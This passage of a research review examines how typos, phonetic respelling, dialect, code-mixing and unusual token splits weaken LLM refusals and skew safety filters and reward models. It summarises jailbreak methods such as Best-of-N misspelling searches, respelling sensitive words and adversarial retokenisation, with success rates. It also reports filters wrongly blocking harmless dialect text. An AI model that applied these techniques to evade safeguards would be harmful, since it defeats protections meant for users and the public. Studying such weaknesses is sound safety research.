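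The success curve doesn't show whether the search found particular misspellings that reliably defeat refusal or just succeeded by chance after many attempts. If every altered version of a request has a 1% chance of working, and each version gets one reply, the success rate after N attempts is 1 − 0.99^N. The rate is the same if 1% of the versions always work and the rest never do.

Repeating the successful prompts would distinguish the two cases, since they would work again 1% of the time in one and 100% of the time in the other. When Hughes and colleagues repeated each successful prompt 100 times at temperature 1, the prompts worked again in 46% of trials on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24% on GPT-4o and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. So some misspelled versions are more effective than others, though few work every time. The 24% rate for GPT-4o is high, given that 500 attempts with unaltered prompts got it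 to comply with only about one request in forty.

The researchers also looked for patterns in the successful alterations. They gave models lists of successful and unsuccessful prompts and asked the models to describe each, but found no significant differences. They also found no significant relationship between the alterations and the content of the request. If refusal depended on a few alarming words, the successful prompts should tend to be those in which these words were damaged. The search was quite informal, however, and could have missed such a pattern.

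### Why the success curve bends

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate roughly follows

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

where N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants for each model. This is a power law, and it appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. With data from the first 1,000 attempts, it predicted the success rate of text attacks at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

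If a single request has a chance p of success per attempt, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. The average over many requests falls more slowly because the requests differ in difficulty. Two sets of 100 requests, with invented numbers, illustrate this. In the first set, every request has a 1% chance of success per attempt. In the second, 10 requests have a 9% chance, 30 have a 0.3% chance and 60 have a 0.01% chance, which also averages about 1%.

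| Attempts | Success rate, equal difficulty | Success rate, unequal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 25 | 22% | 11% |
| 100 | 63% | 18% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 44% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 78% |

In the unequal set, the first hundred attempts unlock the easy requests, and later gains come from harder ones. Real requests also seem to differ in difficulty. Hughes and colleagues ranked them by the number of attempts needed, and the rankings for most pairs of models had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8, so some requests are hard to unlock in almost every model.

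*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains when unequal difficulty produces an exact power law. Suppose that, near p = 0, the density of requests is proportional to p^(b−1). For small p, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), so the average failure rate is roughly proportional to

∫ e^(−Np) p^(b−1) dp

which is proportional to N^(−b) when N is large. The constant b therefore depends on how many very hard requests the test set contains. Llama 3 8B lacked this kind of tail in its distribution of difficulty, and its success curve did not follow a power law either.

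In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that the curve is a true power law. His statistical model assumes that the logarithm of each request's average chance of success follows a normal distribution. This implies fewer extremely hard requests than a power law requires, and an exponent that slowly rises as the attempts continue. He fitted the model to results from up to 100 altered versions of each request, and it predicted success rates at 10,000. He tested language models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding noise to the numerical vectors that represent tokens, and used character changes to check the structure of the statistical model. A rising exponent would explain why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the language models that the attack eventually defeated most often.

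The shape of the curve is not evidence of a weakness specific to refusal. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* finds the same power law when Pythia models make repeated attempts at maths problems, with no attack involved. It appears there because some problems are much harder than others.

### One clean prompt and one misspelled prompt

Ordinary users don't send 10,000 versions of a message, so testing a single attempt better shows what typos do in normal use. David and colleagues used 50 harmless and 50 harmful prompts to compare replies to clean and misspelled text in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. The lighter noise changed an average of 3.3 characters per message through typing, capitalisation and punctuation errors. The heavier noise put a neighbouring-key typo in every second word. A language model judged whether the two replies made the same decision about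 refusing and were otherwise equivalent.

Of the 27 flips on harmful prompts, 15 were towards compliance and 12 towards refusal, a difference that could easily be chance. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 70% of the time. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling cannot explain the flips. The typos seem to have pushed some requests across the threshold in each direction, as the null account predicts.

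Flips towards compliance were concentrated under the heavier noise. For that condition, David and colleagues report flip rates of 20% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 8% for Qwen3. With 49 pairs per model, that is about 22 flips, more than the total number towards compliance, so the rates must include flips in both directions. Only about 5 flips remain for the 147 pairs with lighter noise. A few ordinary typing errors therefore rarely changed these models' decisions, while a typo in every second word changed about one in seven.

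The same experiment includes harmless prompts, a comparison missing from the studies with many attempts. The table shows the percentage of pairs of clean and misspelled prompts that received equivalent replies.

| Model | Harmless, lighter noise | Harmless, heavier noise | Harmful, lighter noise | Harmful, heavier noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82 | 50 | 82 | 63 |
| Qwen3 8B | 96 | 68 | 88 | 76 |
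| Gemma 4 E4B | 92 | 74 | 86 | 63 |

Under heavier noise, Llama and Qwen3 changed their replies to harmless prompts more often than their replies to harmful ones. Only Gemma showed the opposite pattern. But two refusals are easier to match than two long answers, so the measure may overstate the stability of behaviour on harmful prompts. Differences of a few points also mean little with about 50 prompts in each cell.

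These results come from one study of three small models, and they don't rule out a modest bias towards compliance. They are also consistent with the Best-of-N results. If typos make a model slightly more likely to comply with a few requests, a single attempt will barely reveal the effect, but thousands of attempts will find nearly all of those requests.

### Task accuracy under similar noise

Newer and larger models still lose accuracy on ordinary tasks when the text is noisy. In October 2026, Romanou and colleagues reported how a group of word-level changes, including typos, split or merged words and extra spaces, affected accuracy on six multiple-choice tests. The most damaging change lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5, 9.3 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 9.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. Typos alone had a smaller effect in at least one case, lowering Claude Opus 4.5's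 score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 2%.

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of typos by changing one character in 10% of the words. GPT-5.4's average accuracy over four tests of reading, common sense and maths fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with neighbouring-key typos, and to 85.8% when two adjacent letters were swapped. With its thinking mode on, the model's accuracy fell further with neighbouring-key typos, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Romanou and colleagues, however, found that step-by-step reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 slightly, reducing its average loss from 2.8 points to 2.4.

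The losses varied greatly by task. For Llama 3.1 8B, neighbouring-key typos lowered accuracy from 83% to 72% on yes-or-no questions about a passage, and from 70% to 52% on multi-step maths problems. Adding filler words such as "um" had almost no effect on either. Vega and colleagues similarly found that damaging the words of a request usually affected refusal more than adding text beside them. Refusal and reasoning therefore seem sensitive to the same kind of change, as one would expect if noise disrupts how models process prompts in general.

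The answer format may exaggerate some of these losses. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one irrelevant word to factual questions and limited the models' answers to one token. A random word lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy from 64.7% to 60.3%. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. Tests that ask only for the letter of the correct option, such as Romanou and colleagues', could have the same problem.

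Two models allow a rough comparison between refusal and task accuracy:

- **GPT-4o:** In Zhu and colleagues' tests it lost 8.0 points of accuracy with neighbouring-key typos and 6.0 with swapped letters, on a single attempt. In Vega and colleagues' tests, character edits raised its compliance by between 3.6 and 9.3 points, over 25 attempts and with more of the words damaged.
- **Llama 3.1 8B:** It lost about 15 points of accuracy on a single attempt, while 25 attempts with character edits raised its compliance by an average of 7 points under the stricter rule.

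Refusal does not look more fragile than other abilities in either model. The comparison is loose, because the two studies used different noise and multi-step maths leaves far more room for error than a decision to refuse. It is also limited to older models. The tests of refusal that included large commercial models used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others from 2024. The tests of accuracy extend to GPT-5.4, but we can't tell from its loss of accuracy whether typos would also weaken its refusals.

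## Evidence from dialect, informal spelling and mixed languages

Unlike random typos, people's departures from standard spelling are regular when they write in dialect, spell words by sound or mix languages. Pretraining data contains a lot of such writing and safety training probably contains much less, so this writing is a good test of the coverage account. The results vary widely. Spelling sensitive words by sound, in a mixture of Hindi and English, greatly reduced refusal in two models. Plain translation into Chinese dialects had almost no effect, and dialect makes some safety filters block more.

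### How common such writing is

Ryu and colleagues cite two surveys of informal writing. Baldwin and colleagues (2013) found that about a quarter of the tokens on Twitter were missing from a standard vocabulary, compared with 17% in edited English. Names and rare words also count as missing, so informal style accounts for perhaps 8 percentage points of the Twitter figure. Lyddy and colleagues (2014) found non-standard spelling in about a quarter of the words in text messages. Both surveys are more than ten years old, and neither covered messages to chatbots, so they give only a rough idea of what language models receive.

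Dialect is common too. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 30 million speakers for that dialect alone.

### Hindi-English requests spelled by sound

Aswal and Jaiswal took 460 harmful requests from three datasets and wrote three versions of each. The first was a hypothetical scenario in English. The second was a code-mixed version with much of it in Hindi, and the third also respelled sensitive words phonetically, with about 4.5 character edits per prompt.

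Four models answered every version once at each of six temperatures, and the researchers averaged the results. The success rates are therefore per attempt, unlike those in the best-known studies of random typos, which are over 25 or 10,000 attempts. The last three columns of the table show how relevant the non-refusals were. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Success, English | Success, code-mixed | Success, phonetic | Relevance, English | Relevance, code-mixed | Relevance, phonetic |
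|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 34 | 63 | 99 | 98 | 95 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24 | 65 | 55 | 98 | 89 | 65 |
| Mistral 7B | 68 | 74 | 68 | 99 | 94 | 74 |

Changing prompts from code-mixed to phonetic text raised the attack success rate by 25 percentage points in GPT-4o-mini and 28 in Llama 3 8B. Nearly all the non-refusals stayed on topic, so the models still understood the prompts even though they refused fewer of them. Success rates hardly changed with temperature, so random sampling explains little of the effect.

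The other two models fit this pattern less well. Code-mixing raised Gemma's success rate by about 40 points, but respelling then lowered it by 10 points, and about a third of its non-refusals no longer addressed the request. Mistral already complied with 68% of the English requests, which left little room for an increase, and respelling mainly made its answers less relevant. The unusual spelling seems to have made the requests harder for these two models to understand.

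In Vega and colleagues' tests, random character edits raised the attack success rate on Llama 3 8B by an average of 12 points over 25 attempts. Aswal and Jaiswal's phonetic respelling raised it by 28 points per attempt. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different requests, but the large gap suggests that which words are altered matters more than how many characters are. Aswal and Jaiswal deliberately respelled the sensitive words, which are the ones that matter if refusal depends on surface cues.

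The researchers also combined the requests with four jailbreak templates, which are standard instructions telling the model to ignore its rules. With these templates, the success rate of the phonetic version fell to at most 18% in GPT-4o-mini and 21% in Llama 3 8B. Both models could evidently still refuse respelled requests when the prompt contained other signs of an attack. Respelling may therefore remove a cue for refusal without removing the ability to refuse.

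However, all three versions in the experiment used a hypothetical scenario, so we don't know what respelling alone would do to a direct request. The hypothetical framing probably matters, because when Aswal and Jaiswal tested an older attack that mixes many languages in one prompt, the hypothetical version succeeded 11 to 16 points more often than the direct one, depending on the model.

The phonetic version also contained more Hindi. In one published example, Hindi words replace a sensitive English word and several neutral ones. The researchers report no version that respells only the English text, which would have separated the effect of spelling from that of Hindi. GPT-4o-mini was both the judge and one of the tested models, although its scores agreed well with human ratings in two checks.

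A similar effect appeared in image generation. Attacks succeeded more often against ChatGPT and Nano Banana Pro, a model based on Gemini 3 Pro, so the weakness is not limited to small or old models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused fewer of the altered requests, but a separate moderation filter blocked many of the images. Without a jailbreak template, attacks on this model succeeded less often overall with code-mixed requests than with English ones.

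### Chinese dialects with and without optimised prompts

Studies of dialect attacks often combine a dialect with an automated search for effective prompts. *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (Xu, 2026) separated the two, using 50 AdvBench requests, two target models (GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner) and three varieties of Chinese (classical Chinese, Shanghainese and Cantonese). Each request appeared in six conditions, for a total of 1,800 evaluations.

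Three conditions used plain requests in English, standard Mandarin or the dialect. The success rate never exceeded 8% for any combination of model, variety and condition. Pooled, there were 5 successes for English, 8 for Mandarin and 9 for the dialects, out of 300 requests for each. Differences this small could easily be chance. A dialect effect of a few percentage points remains possible, but these results rule out anything near the jump in the Hindi-English study.

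The other three conditions used an optimiser that varied features such as the role, the metaphor and the style of expression. The success rate was 98% to 100% in all three, including the one in standard Mandarin. Xu also tried strategies with no Chinese cultural content, and these succeeded on every request even in English, usually on the first or second attempt. Dialect was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Because the optimised prompts add new content, their success is weak evidence about the effect of form.

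The near-perfect success rates depend heavily on the scoring. GPT-4o was both the main judge and a target, and the success rate was 88.8% with a second judge. The scoring also gave up to 20 bonus points for keywords, and a reply needed 80 points to count as a success. Xu rescored a sample of 216 replies, half of them from unoptimised prompts. Without the bonus, the success rate in this sample was about 5% with GPT-4o as judge and about 45% with the second judge. The size of the framing effect is therefore uncertain. The finding about plain translations is more secure, because their success rate stayed low even when Xu halved the threshold.

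Two differences may explain why the Hindi-English requests worked so much better than the plain Chinese ones. The Hindi-English requests used a hypothetical scenario and deliberate misspellings, while Xu's plain translations used neither. Written Chinese dialects also share many characters with Mandarin, so the words most likely to trigger a refusal may have stayed the same in translation. If either difference is responsible, the spelling of key words, alone or combined with a scenario, explains the results better than dialect itself.

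### African languages, alone and mixed with English

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested requests in seven African languages, both alone and mixed with English. Full translation changes a request much more than a typo does, but the study separates compliance from failed comprehension, which many studies of translated attacks do not. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, a harmful answer or a deflection, meaning an off-target reply that was not a refusal.

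Across 16 models and three sets of requests, the average refusal rate was 78.1% in English and 62.7% in the African languages. Deflections replaced most of the lost refusals, rising from 6.1% to 20.1%, while harmful answers rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%.

The effect is clearer on standard requests than in this average. Two of the three sets contain requests with African settings, and models answered these fairly often even in English. For one of these sets, the researchers kept only requests that GPT-5.2 did not readily refuse, which raises the English baseline. The third set contains 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a standard English collection, translated without changing their content. The table shows the percentages for this set, averaged over the seven African languages.

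| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, African languages | Deflections, English | Deflections, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 15 | 2 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 32 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7 | 18 | 1 | 9 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 12 |

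Translation raised compliance in seven of these eight models. Compliance rose by 30 points in Claude Haiku 4.5 but by only 2 in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the weakness isn't inevitable.

Harmless requests partly control for comprehension. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 47% of the harmless requests in English and about 38% of their translations into six of the languages, while its deflections rose from 12% to 39%. Translation therefore damaged comprehension, but the model still gave many more harmful answers to translated requests than to English ones. For this model, refusal seems to have suffered more than comprehension.

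Mixing languages had a different effect. Akinode and colleagues compared requests written entirely in an African language with code-switched versions that alternated between that language and English. Code-switching reduced deflections by 8 points in GPT-4o and 15 in Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmful answers also became less common on average in all six models tested, by between 0.9 and 7.9 points. They should have become more common in these two models if the models had understood the requests better without recognising them as harmful.

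Code-switched requests got about as many harmful answers as English ones in GPT-4o (24% for both) and GPT-5.2 (10% compared with 9%), and fewer in Claude Opus 4.8 (11% compared with 20%). These requests came from the set with the raised English baseline, which may hide a small effect. Still, mixing languages is probably not enough to undo refusal in these models. In the Hindi-English study, code-mixing alone raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 10% to 25%, but that study used a hypothetical scenario and Hindi in a non-native script.

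The judge is a weak point of *TukaBench*. Native speakers labelled 1,500 replies, and the judge agreed with their majority label in only 65% of cases, with agreement ranging from 57% for Amharic to 80% for Swahili. The native speakers labelled 26% of GPT-5.2's replies as harmful answers, while the judge labelled 9% as harmful over the full test. The 50 requests in the human sample may have been unusually effective, but the judge may also have missed many harmful answers.

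### Safety filters that react to dialect

Safety systems can also fail by blocking harmless text. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters that check prompts for image generators. These filters are separate classifiers, but developers train them on labelled examples, so their training can have the same gaps as a chat model's safety training. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to translate 4,616 prompts from standard American English into five other varieties of English.

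One open filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard English. The rate rose to 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. It hardly changed in Indian English and fell by 7.5 points in Jamaican English. The OpenAI Moderation API caught 30.0% of harmful prompts in standard English, but its rate was 3.1 points lower in African American English and 4.6 points lower in Jamaican English.

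Kim and colleagues tested whether these effects were specific to dialect or whether any unusual text would produce them. They added random typos to each standard prompt until it was as far from the original as the dialect version was, measuring distance with CLIP, a model that represents text as vectors. The table shows how dialect and matched typos changed the filters' results, in percentage points.

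| Filter and measure | Variety | Change with dialect | Change with matched typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T, harmless prompts flagged | African American | +16.8 | 0.0 |
| NSFW-T, harmless prompts flagged | Chicano | +28.2 | −0.1 |
| NSFW-T, harmless prompts flagged | Indian | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation API, harmful prompts caught | African American | −3.1 | −1.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation API, harmful prompts caught | Jamaican | −4.6 | −2.8 |

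Typos cannot explain the false alarms in NSFW-T, which appear only with some dialects. For the OpenAI filter, typos account for more than half of the loss in Jamaican English and over a third of the loss in African American English, so its weakness on these dialects is partly a general response to noise. The typo control is imperfect because two texts at the same distance in CLIP may affect another filter very differently.

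Machine translation may also have added to the false alarms. For example, the African American version of one prompt describes an "unmade bed" as "all messed up", which adds slang as well as dialect. Kim and colleagues translated all the dialect prompts back into standard English and found little change in meaning or toxicity. But no native speakers checked the prompts, and translating them back could remove any slang that set off the filter.

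The researchers also retrained a filter of the same type as NSFW-T. When the training data contained only standard English, the filter's false-alarm rates on dialect and standard English prompts differed by an average of 11.5 points, although this varied greatly between runs. The gap almost disappeared once dialect made up 1% of the data. This supports the coverage account for filters, but the test was easy because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so a filter could score well by learning to tell the collections apart.

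Spelling sensitive words by sound affected the OpenAI filter much more than dialect did. Aswal and Jaiswal found that it flagged about 61% of their harmful English prompts but only about 7% of the phonetic versions. They also considered a filter that blocks text with low probability under a small language model. Harmful and harmless prompts were about equally probable after the same respelling, so this filter would block ordinary Hindi-English messages along with harmful ones.

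Dialect doesn't always have much more effect than other noise. Ryu and colleagues compared two versions of informal text, one ending in internet fillers such as "lol" and the other in particles from Singaporean, Indian or West African English, such as "lah". With about 30% of the words altered, the least stable automated judge changed 10.6% of its verdicts on social bias with the fillers and 12.0% with the particles. Ordinary typos changed 10.7%. The test covered only particles, which are a small part of a dialect.

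### Reward models and African American English

Dialect can also affect training. Many developers use a reward model, which is trained on human preferences, to score replies during reinforcement learning. If its scores are less reliable for requests in dialect, the language model gets a poorer training signal on them.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They used rules to translate the prompts and replies into African American English, which they call African American Language. All 17 models then chose the better reply less often. The drop averaged 4 percentage points, was 7 at most, and was statistically significant in 12 models.

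For a question about a partner's phone PIN, one model preferred the refusal in standard English but the reply that revealed the PIN in the translated version. For a question about putting down a sick dog, another model preferred a sympathetic answer in standard English but a refusal after translation. Errors like these could teach a model to comply when it should refuse in some cases and to refuse needlessly in others.

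The study did not include a control with ordinary typos, so some of the drop may come from noise. The translation rules also changed spelling to imitate pronunciation, which produced forms such as "uploat" for "upload". Native speakers had rated text from the spelling rules as only moderately natural (3 out of 5).

Evidence on whether reward models penalise African American English itself differs between machine-translated and human-written text. On machine-translated replies, all 17 models gave higher scores to standard English. On 2,365 pairs whose African American English came from real speakers, six models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored African American English significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. Neither test is ideal, since the first relies on machine translation and the second uses mostly social media posts without a prompt, which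 reward models don't normally score. But the difference in results suggests that machine translation causes much of the apparent penalty.

### Prejudice that appears only through dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, studied a different trained behaviour, the avoidance of racist stereotypes. Without mentioning race, they gave 12 models a text in either African American English or standard English and measured which adjectives each model associated with the writer. In a separate test, they asked the models directly about African Americans.

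The two tests gave very different results. GPT-4's strongest associations with African Americans included "passionate" and "intelligent", but those with writers of African American English included "suspicious" and "aggressive". Dialect also affected the models' decisions in hypothetical trials. When the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models chose to convict in 68.7% of cases if the text was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English.

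The researchers compared GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, with GPT-3.5 to see what that training had changed. They rated the associations from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Association | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| With African Americans, named directly | −0.22 | +1.05 |
| With writers of African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement for direct questions was large, while the small change for dialect could easily be due to chance. Human feedback seems to have changed how the model responds to mentions of race without removing the associations learned in pretraining. This fits the coverage account if trainers corrected only open racism, and it also fits the idea of a thin change over the base model. But the comparison involves only one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways.

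Hidden prejudice against African American English isn't quite a case of a small perturbation undoing a trained behaviour. Dialect carries far more social information about the writer than a typo does, and the prejudice consists of using that information. Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether the models responded negatively to any dialect or to any departure from standard English, and found that neither could explain the stereotypes. Larger models processed African American English better but showed more of the prejudice, so poor comprehension doesn't explain it either.

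Later work finds that newer models still treat African American English differently, although it measures something else. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on real tweets and their translations into standard English. All six were more likely to continue a text in standard English, even when it began in the dialect. Sentence structure influenced this most, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody". The models also gave the two versions of a tweet different sentiment labels in 15% to 53% of cases, though some translations may have changed the tone.

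All six models were instruction-tuned, so the comparison doesn't show whether the preference came from pretraining or fine-tuning. Reward models that score standard English higher could strengthen the preference, but the mixed results on human-written text make this uncertain.

### Separating dialect from noise, translation and framing

The best evidence for an effect of dialect itself comes from NSFW-T's false alarms and from the hidden stereotypes, because researchers compared both with other kinds of unusual text. Neither finding involves a chat model that stops refusing. The OpenAI filter's missed detections are partly due to noise, and the reward models' preference for standard English may be largely due to machine translation. In the African-language tests, models often stopped refusing because they didn't understand the request, and in the Chinese tests only the optimised framing had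 a large effect.

The Hindi-English study is therefore the strongest evidence here that a model can fail to refuse a request it still understands, but the evidence mainly concerns how people spell sensitive words. A more decisive experiment would use direct requests in plain English and respell either the sensitive words or an equal number of neutral ones. If refusals fell by a similar amount in both cases, that would favour the coverage account over the surface-cue account.

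## How token splits and trigger words affect refusal inside the model

Respelling a sensitive word changes both its letters and the tokens the model receives. Retokenisation changes only the tokens, so it can show whether an unusual split is enough to weaken refusal. Swapping one correctly spelled word for another tests the role of the word itself. Retokenisation and word swaps both affect refusal, but the tests also show that other fine-tuned behaviour can survive on input unlike the training examples.

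### The same text in different tokens

Llama 3's tokeniser splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin". Geh and colleagues point out that its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", so the word can be given to the model as those two tokens instead. The text looks the same, but the model receives a sequence that its tokeniser would never have produced in training.

A typo may move the token boundaries, remove a familiar word or alter the meaning. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* notes that retokenisation changes only the token boundaries. Retokenisation is therefore the cleanest test of form. If a model refuses a request under one split and complies under another, a change in wording can't explain the difference.

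Even a clean test of token splits can be severe, because some experiments break every word into single characters, which changes the token sequence far more than a few typos do. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, OLMo 2 7B failed more often on retokenised prompts than on prompts with typos. The comparison is rough because the typos were only in the plain-language description of each problem.

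The test is also artificial, because users of a text-only service can't choose how their input is split. The service applies its own tokeniser, which restores the canonical split. Retokenisation is therefore more useful for diagnosing a weakness than for estimating how often it appears in ordinary use.

### Compliance on unusual splits

Geh and colleagues measured how comprehension and compliance change as a split differs more from the canonical one. They defined distance as the number of tokens in the new split that have no match in the canonical one. Splitting "penguin" into "peng" and "uin" gives a distance of 2 because both tokens are new.

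The comprehension test used 15 multiple-choice questions, with 128 splits of each sampled at every distance. The models were Llama 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and OLMo 2 7B. Accuracy fell smoothly with distance, so a split close to the canonical one did little harm. But each question is worth almost 7 percentage points, so the curves are weak evidence of how much comprehension a model loses on other material.

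The compliance test used a single harmful request. The researchers sampled 16 splits at each distance from the canonical split, drew 32 replies to each and scored them with StrongREJECT, which gives 0 to a refusal and up to 1 to a specific and convincing answer. Scores tended to be lowest on the canonical split. With distance, they rose and then fell in Llama 3, but mostly kept rising in OLMo 2. The Llama 3 curve is consistent with refusal weakening before comprehension, since a model that no longer understands the request can't give a useful answer. But one request is too few to establish the pattern.

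A larger test covered three sets of harmful requests. For each request, the researchers chose a split that made a compliant reply likely, rather than a random one. The table shows the average StrongREJECT score on the canonical split and on the chosen one.

| Model | AdvBench | Malicious | Masterkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.02 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.52 | 0.27 → 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.02 → 0.15 | 0.04 → 0.10 | 0.22 → 0.29 |
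| OLMo 2 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.23 → 0.37 |

Scores rose in all nine cases, with the largest rise for Llama 3. An average of 0.28 could come from a few excellent answers or many mediocre ones, so the scores are not success rates. They do show that the models interpreted many of the requests correctly, since an off-topic reply would score close to 0.

Because these scores use the worst split for each request, they show that bad splits exist for many requests but give little evidence about the effect of a typical split. A fair comparison would also choose the worst split for each harmless question and measure how far accuracy fell.

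Retokenisation can also change results on tasks unrelated to safety. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, it made OLMo 2 7B less reliable on average, but on some programming problems the model failed less often than with the canonically tokenised prompt. Some flips from refusal to compliance may therefore result from this general instability.

Results from safety filters partly test this explanation. Geh and colleagues gave the splits chosen for Llama 3 to Llama Guard, a separate classifier with the same tokeniser. It let through 16% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 3% on the canonical split, and 56% of the Masterkey requests, compared with 33%. These splits weren't chosen to mislead the filter, so the search alone can't explain the increase. ShieldGemma, tested with the splits chosen for Gemma 2, also let more requests through, but it missed more than half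 of them even on the canonical split.

### How models recover the original words

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of comprehension in *Broken Tokens?*. They gave three instruction-tuned models 20 benchmarks covering knowledge, reading, maths and other skills. They split the text into tokens at random in one condition and into single characters in another. The table shows the average share of normal performance each model kept.

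| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 79% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73% | 62% |

Comprehension therefore survives retokenisation well in some models and only partly in others. Geh and colleagues suggest that compliance kept rising in OLMo 2 in the smaller test because it retained the meaning better than their other two models. That may be true, since the other two were much smaller, but OLMo 2 still lost about a quarter of its performance on the 20 benchmarks. This broader decline makes it hard to call its loss of refusal a weakness specific to safety.

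Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, found that models largely reassemble words that have been split into pieces. They split questions into single characters and, at each layer, listed the five vocabulary tokens that best matched the internal state at each character. They then counted how many of the question's original tokens appeared in these lists. In the best layer, Gemma 2 9B recovered about 96% of the original tokens, Llama 3.2 3B between 56% and 71%, and Qwen 2.5 7B a little over half.

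Finding a word in the internal state doesn't prove that the model uses it, so the researchers also removed it. If h is the state at one of the word's characters and w is a vector of length 1 that represents the word, the edit is

h ← h − (h · w) w

which deletes the part of the state that points towards the word. Removal from the early layers onwards lowered accuracy substantially. When the removal began in later layers, it made little difference, presumably because the model had already used the word. The researchers also blocked attention between characters of the same word in early layers, and both word recovery and accuracy fell.

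When a model recovers words seems to matter as much as how many it recovers. Llama 3.2 3B recovered only about a quarter of the words in its early layers and most of the rest much later. Removing the early recoveries greatly harmed its performance, while the late ones contributed almost nothing to the task. The model also lost more than 30 points of accuracy on character-level input, far more than the other two models. Qwen 2.5 7B lost fewer than 10 points despite recovering only about half the tokens, so the recovery score alone doesn't predict robustness across model families.

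Word recovery is a problem for the surface-cue account. If the model rebuilds "penguin" from pieces, it should be able to rebuild an alarming word too, which would restore the cue for refusal. The account could still hold if the model recovered the word too late or too weakly to trigger refusal. Yang and colleagues studied only question answering, so their results don't settle this for harmful requests.

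### Supervised fine-tuning makes models more tolerant

Geh and colleagues attribute the difference between comprehension and refusal to the scale of training. They argue that pretraining is so large that the meaning of a text carries over to many of its possible token splits, while safety training is much smaller and may not carry over in the same way. But experiments comparing training stages show that fine-tuning can carry over to unusual splits very well.

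Zheng and colleagues gave character-level prompts to models from successive training stages of the OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 families. The base models could not write coherent replies. At best, 32% of the words in their replies were among the 10,000 most common English words, and many of the rest were garbled, such as "haviin". Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, and later stages added less.

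The base models could recognise unusually split words better than their replies suggest. When asked to repeat a word given in an unusual split, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 91% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92%. Both also seemed to treat the split as a spelling mistake. When given a misspelled word and a correctly spelled word in an unusual split, the base version picked out the misspelling 48% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 56%, where guessing would give 50%.

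These results suggest that a base model continues text in the style it finds, so it responds to a prompt that looks misspelled with more misspellings, while supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer fluently whatever the prompt looks like. To test this, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B several times, changing one part of the procedure each time. The share of common words in the replies was 79% with the usual procedure, but 7% when the training text ran the instruction and the reply together without markers between them. A plain question-and-answer format worked about as well as the usual chat format. The model apparently had to learn that the prompt and the reply were separate turns.

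A second comparison, in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, tested the same OLMo 2 7B model on the HumanEval problems throughout training. The researchers made many retokenised versions of each problem and counted it as solved if at least one of k versions led to a working program. The model always chose the most probable next token, so different answers could come only from different splits. Success rose gradually during pretraining and sharply at supervised fine-tuning. Preference training raised it further, and the final reinforcement learning stage added little.

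Success on canonical prompts rose at the same points, so much of the improvement may reflect better programming ability. The gap between canonical and retokenised prompts remained at every stage. The paper concludes that tolerance of unusual splits improves with general competence and is not a separate skill. Its results therefore show that fine-tuning improved performance on unusual splits, but not that it made the model less sensitive to how the prompt was split.

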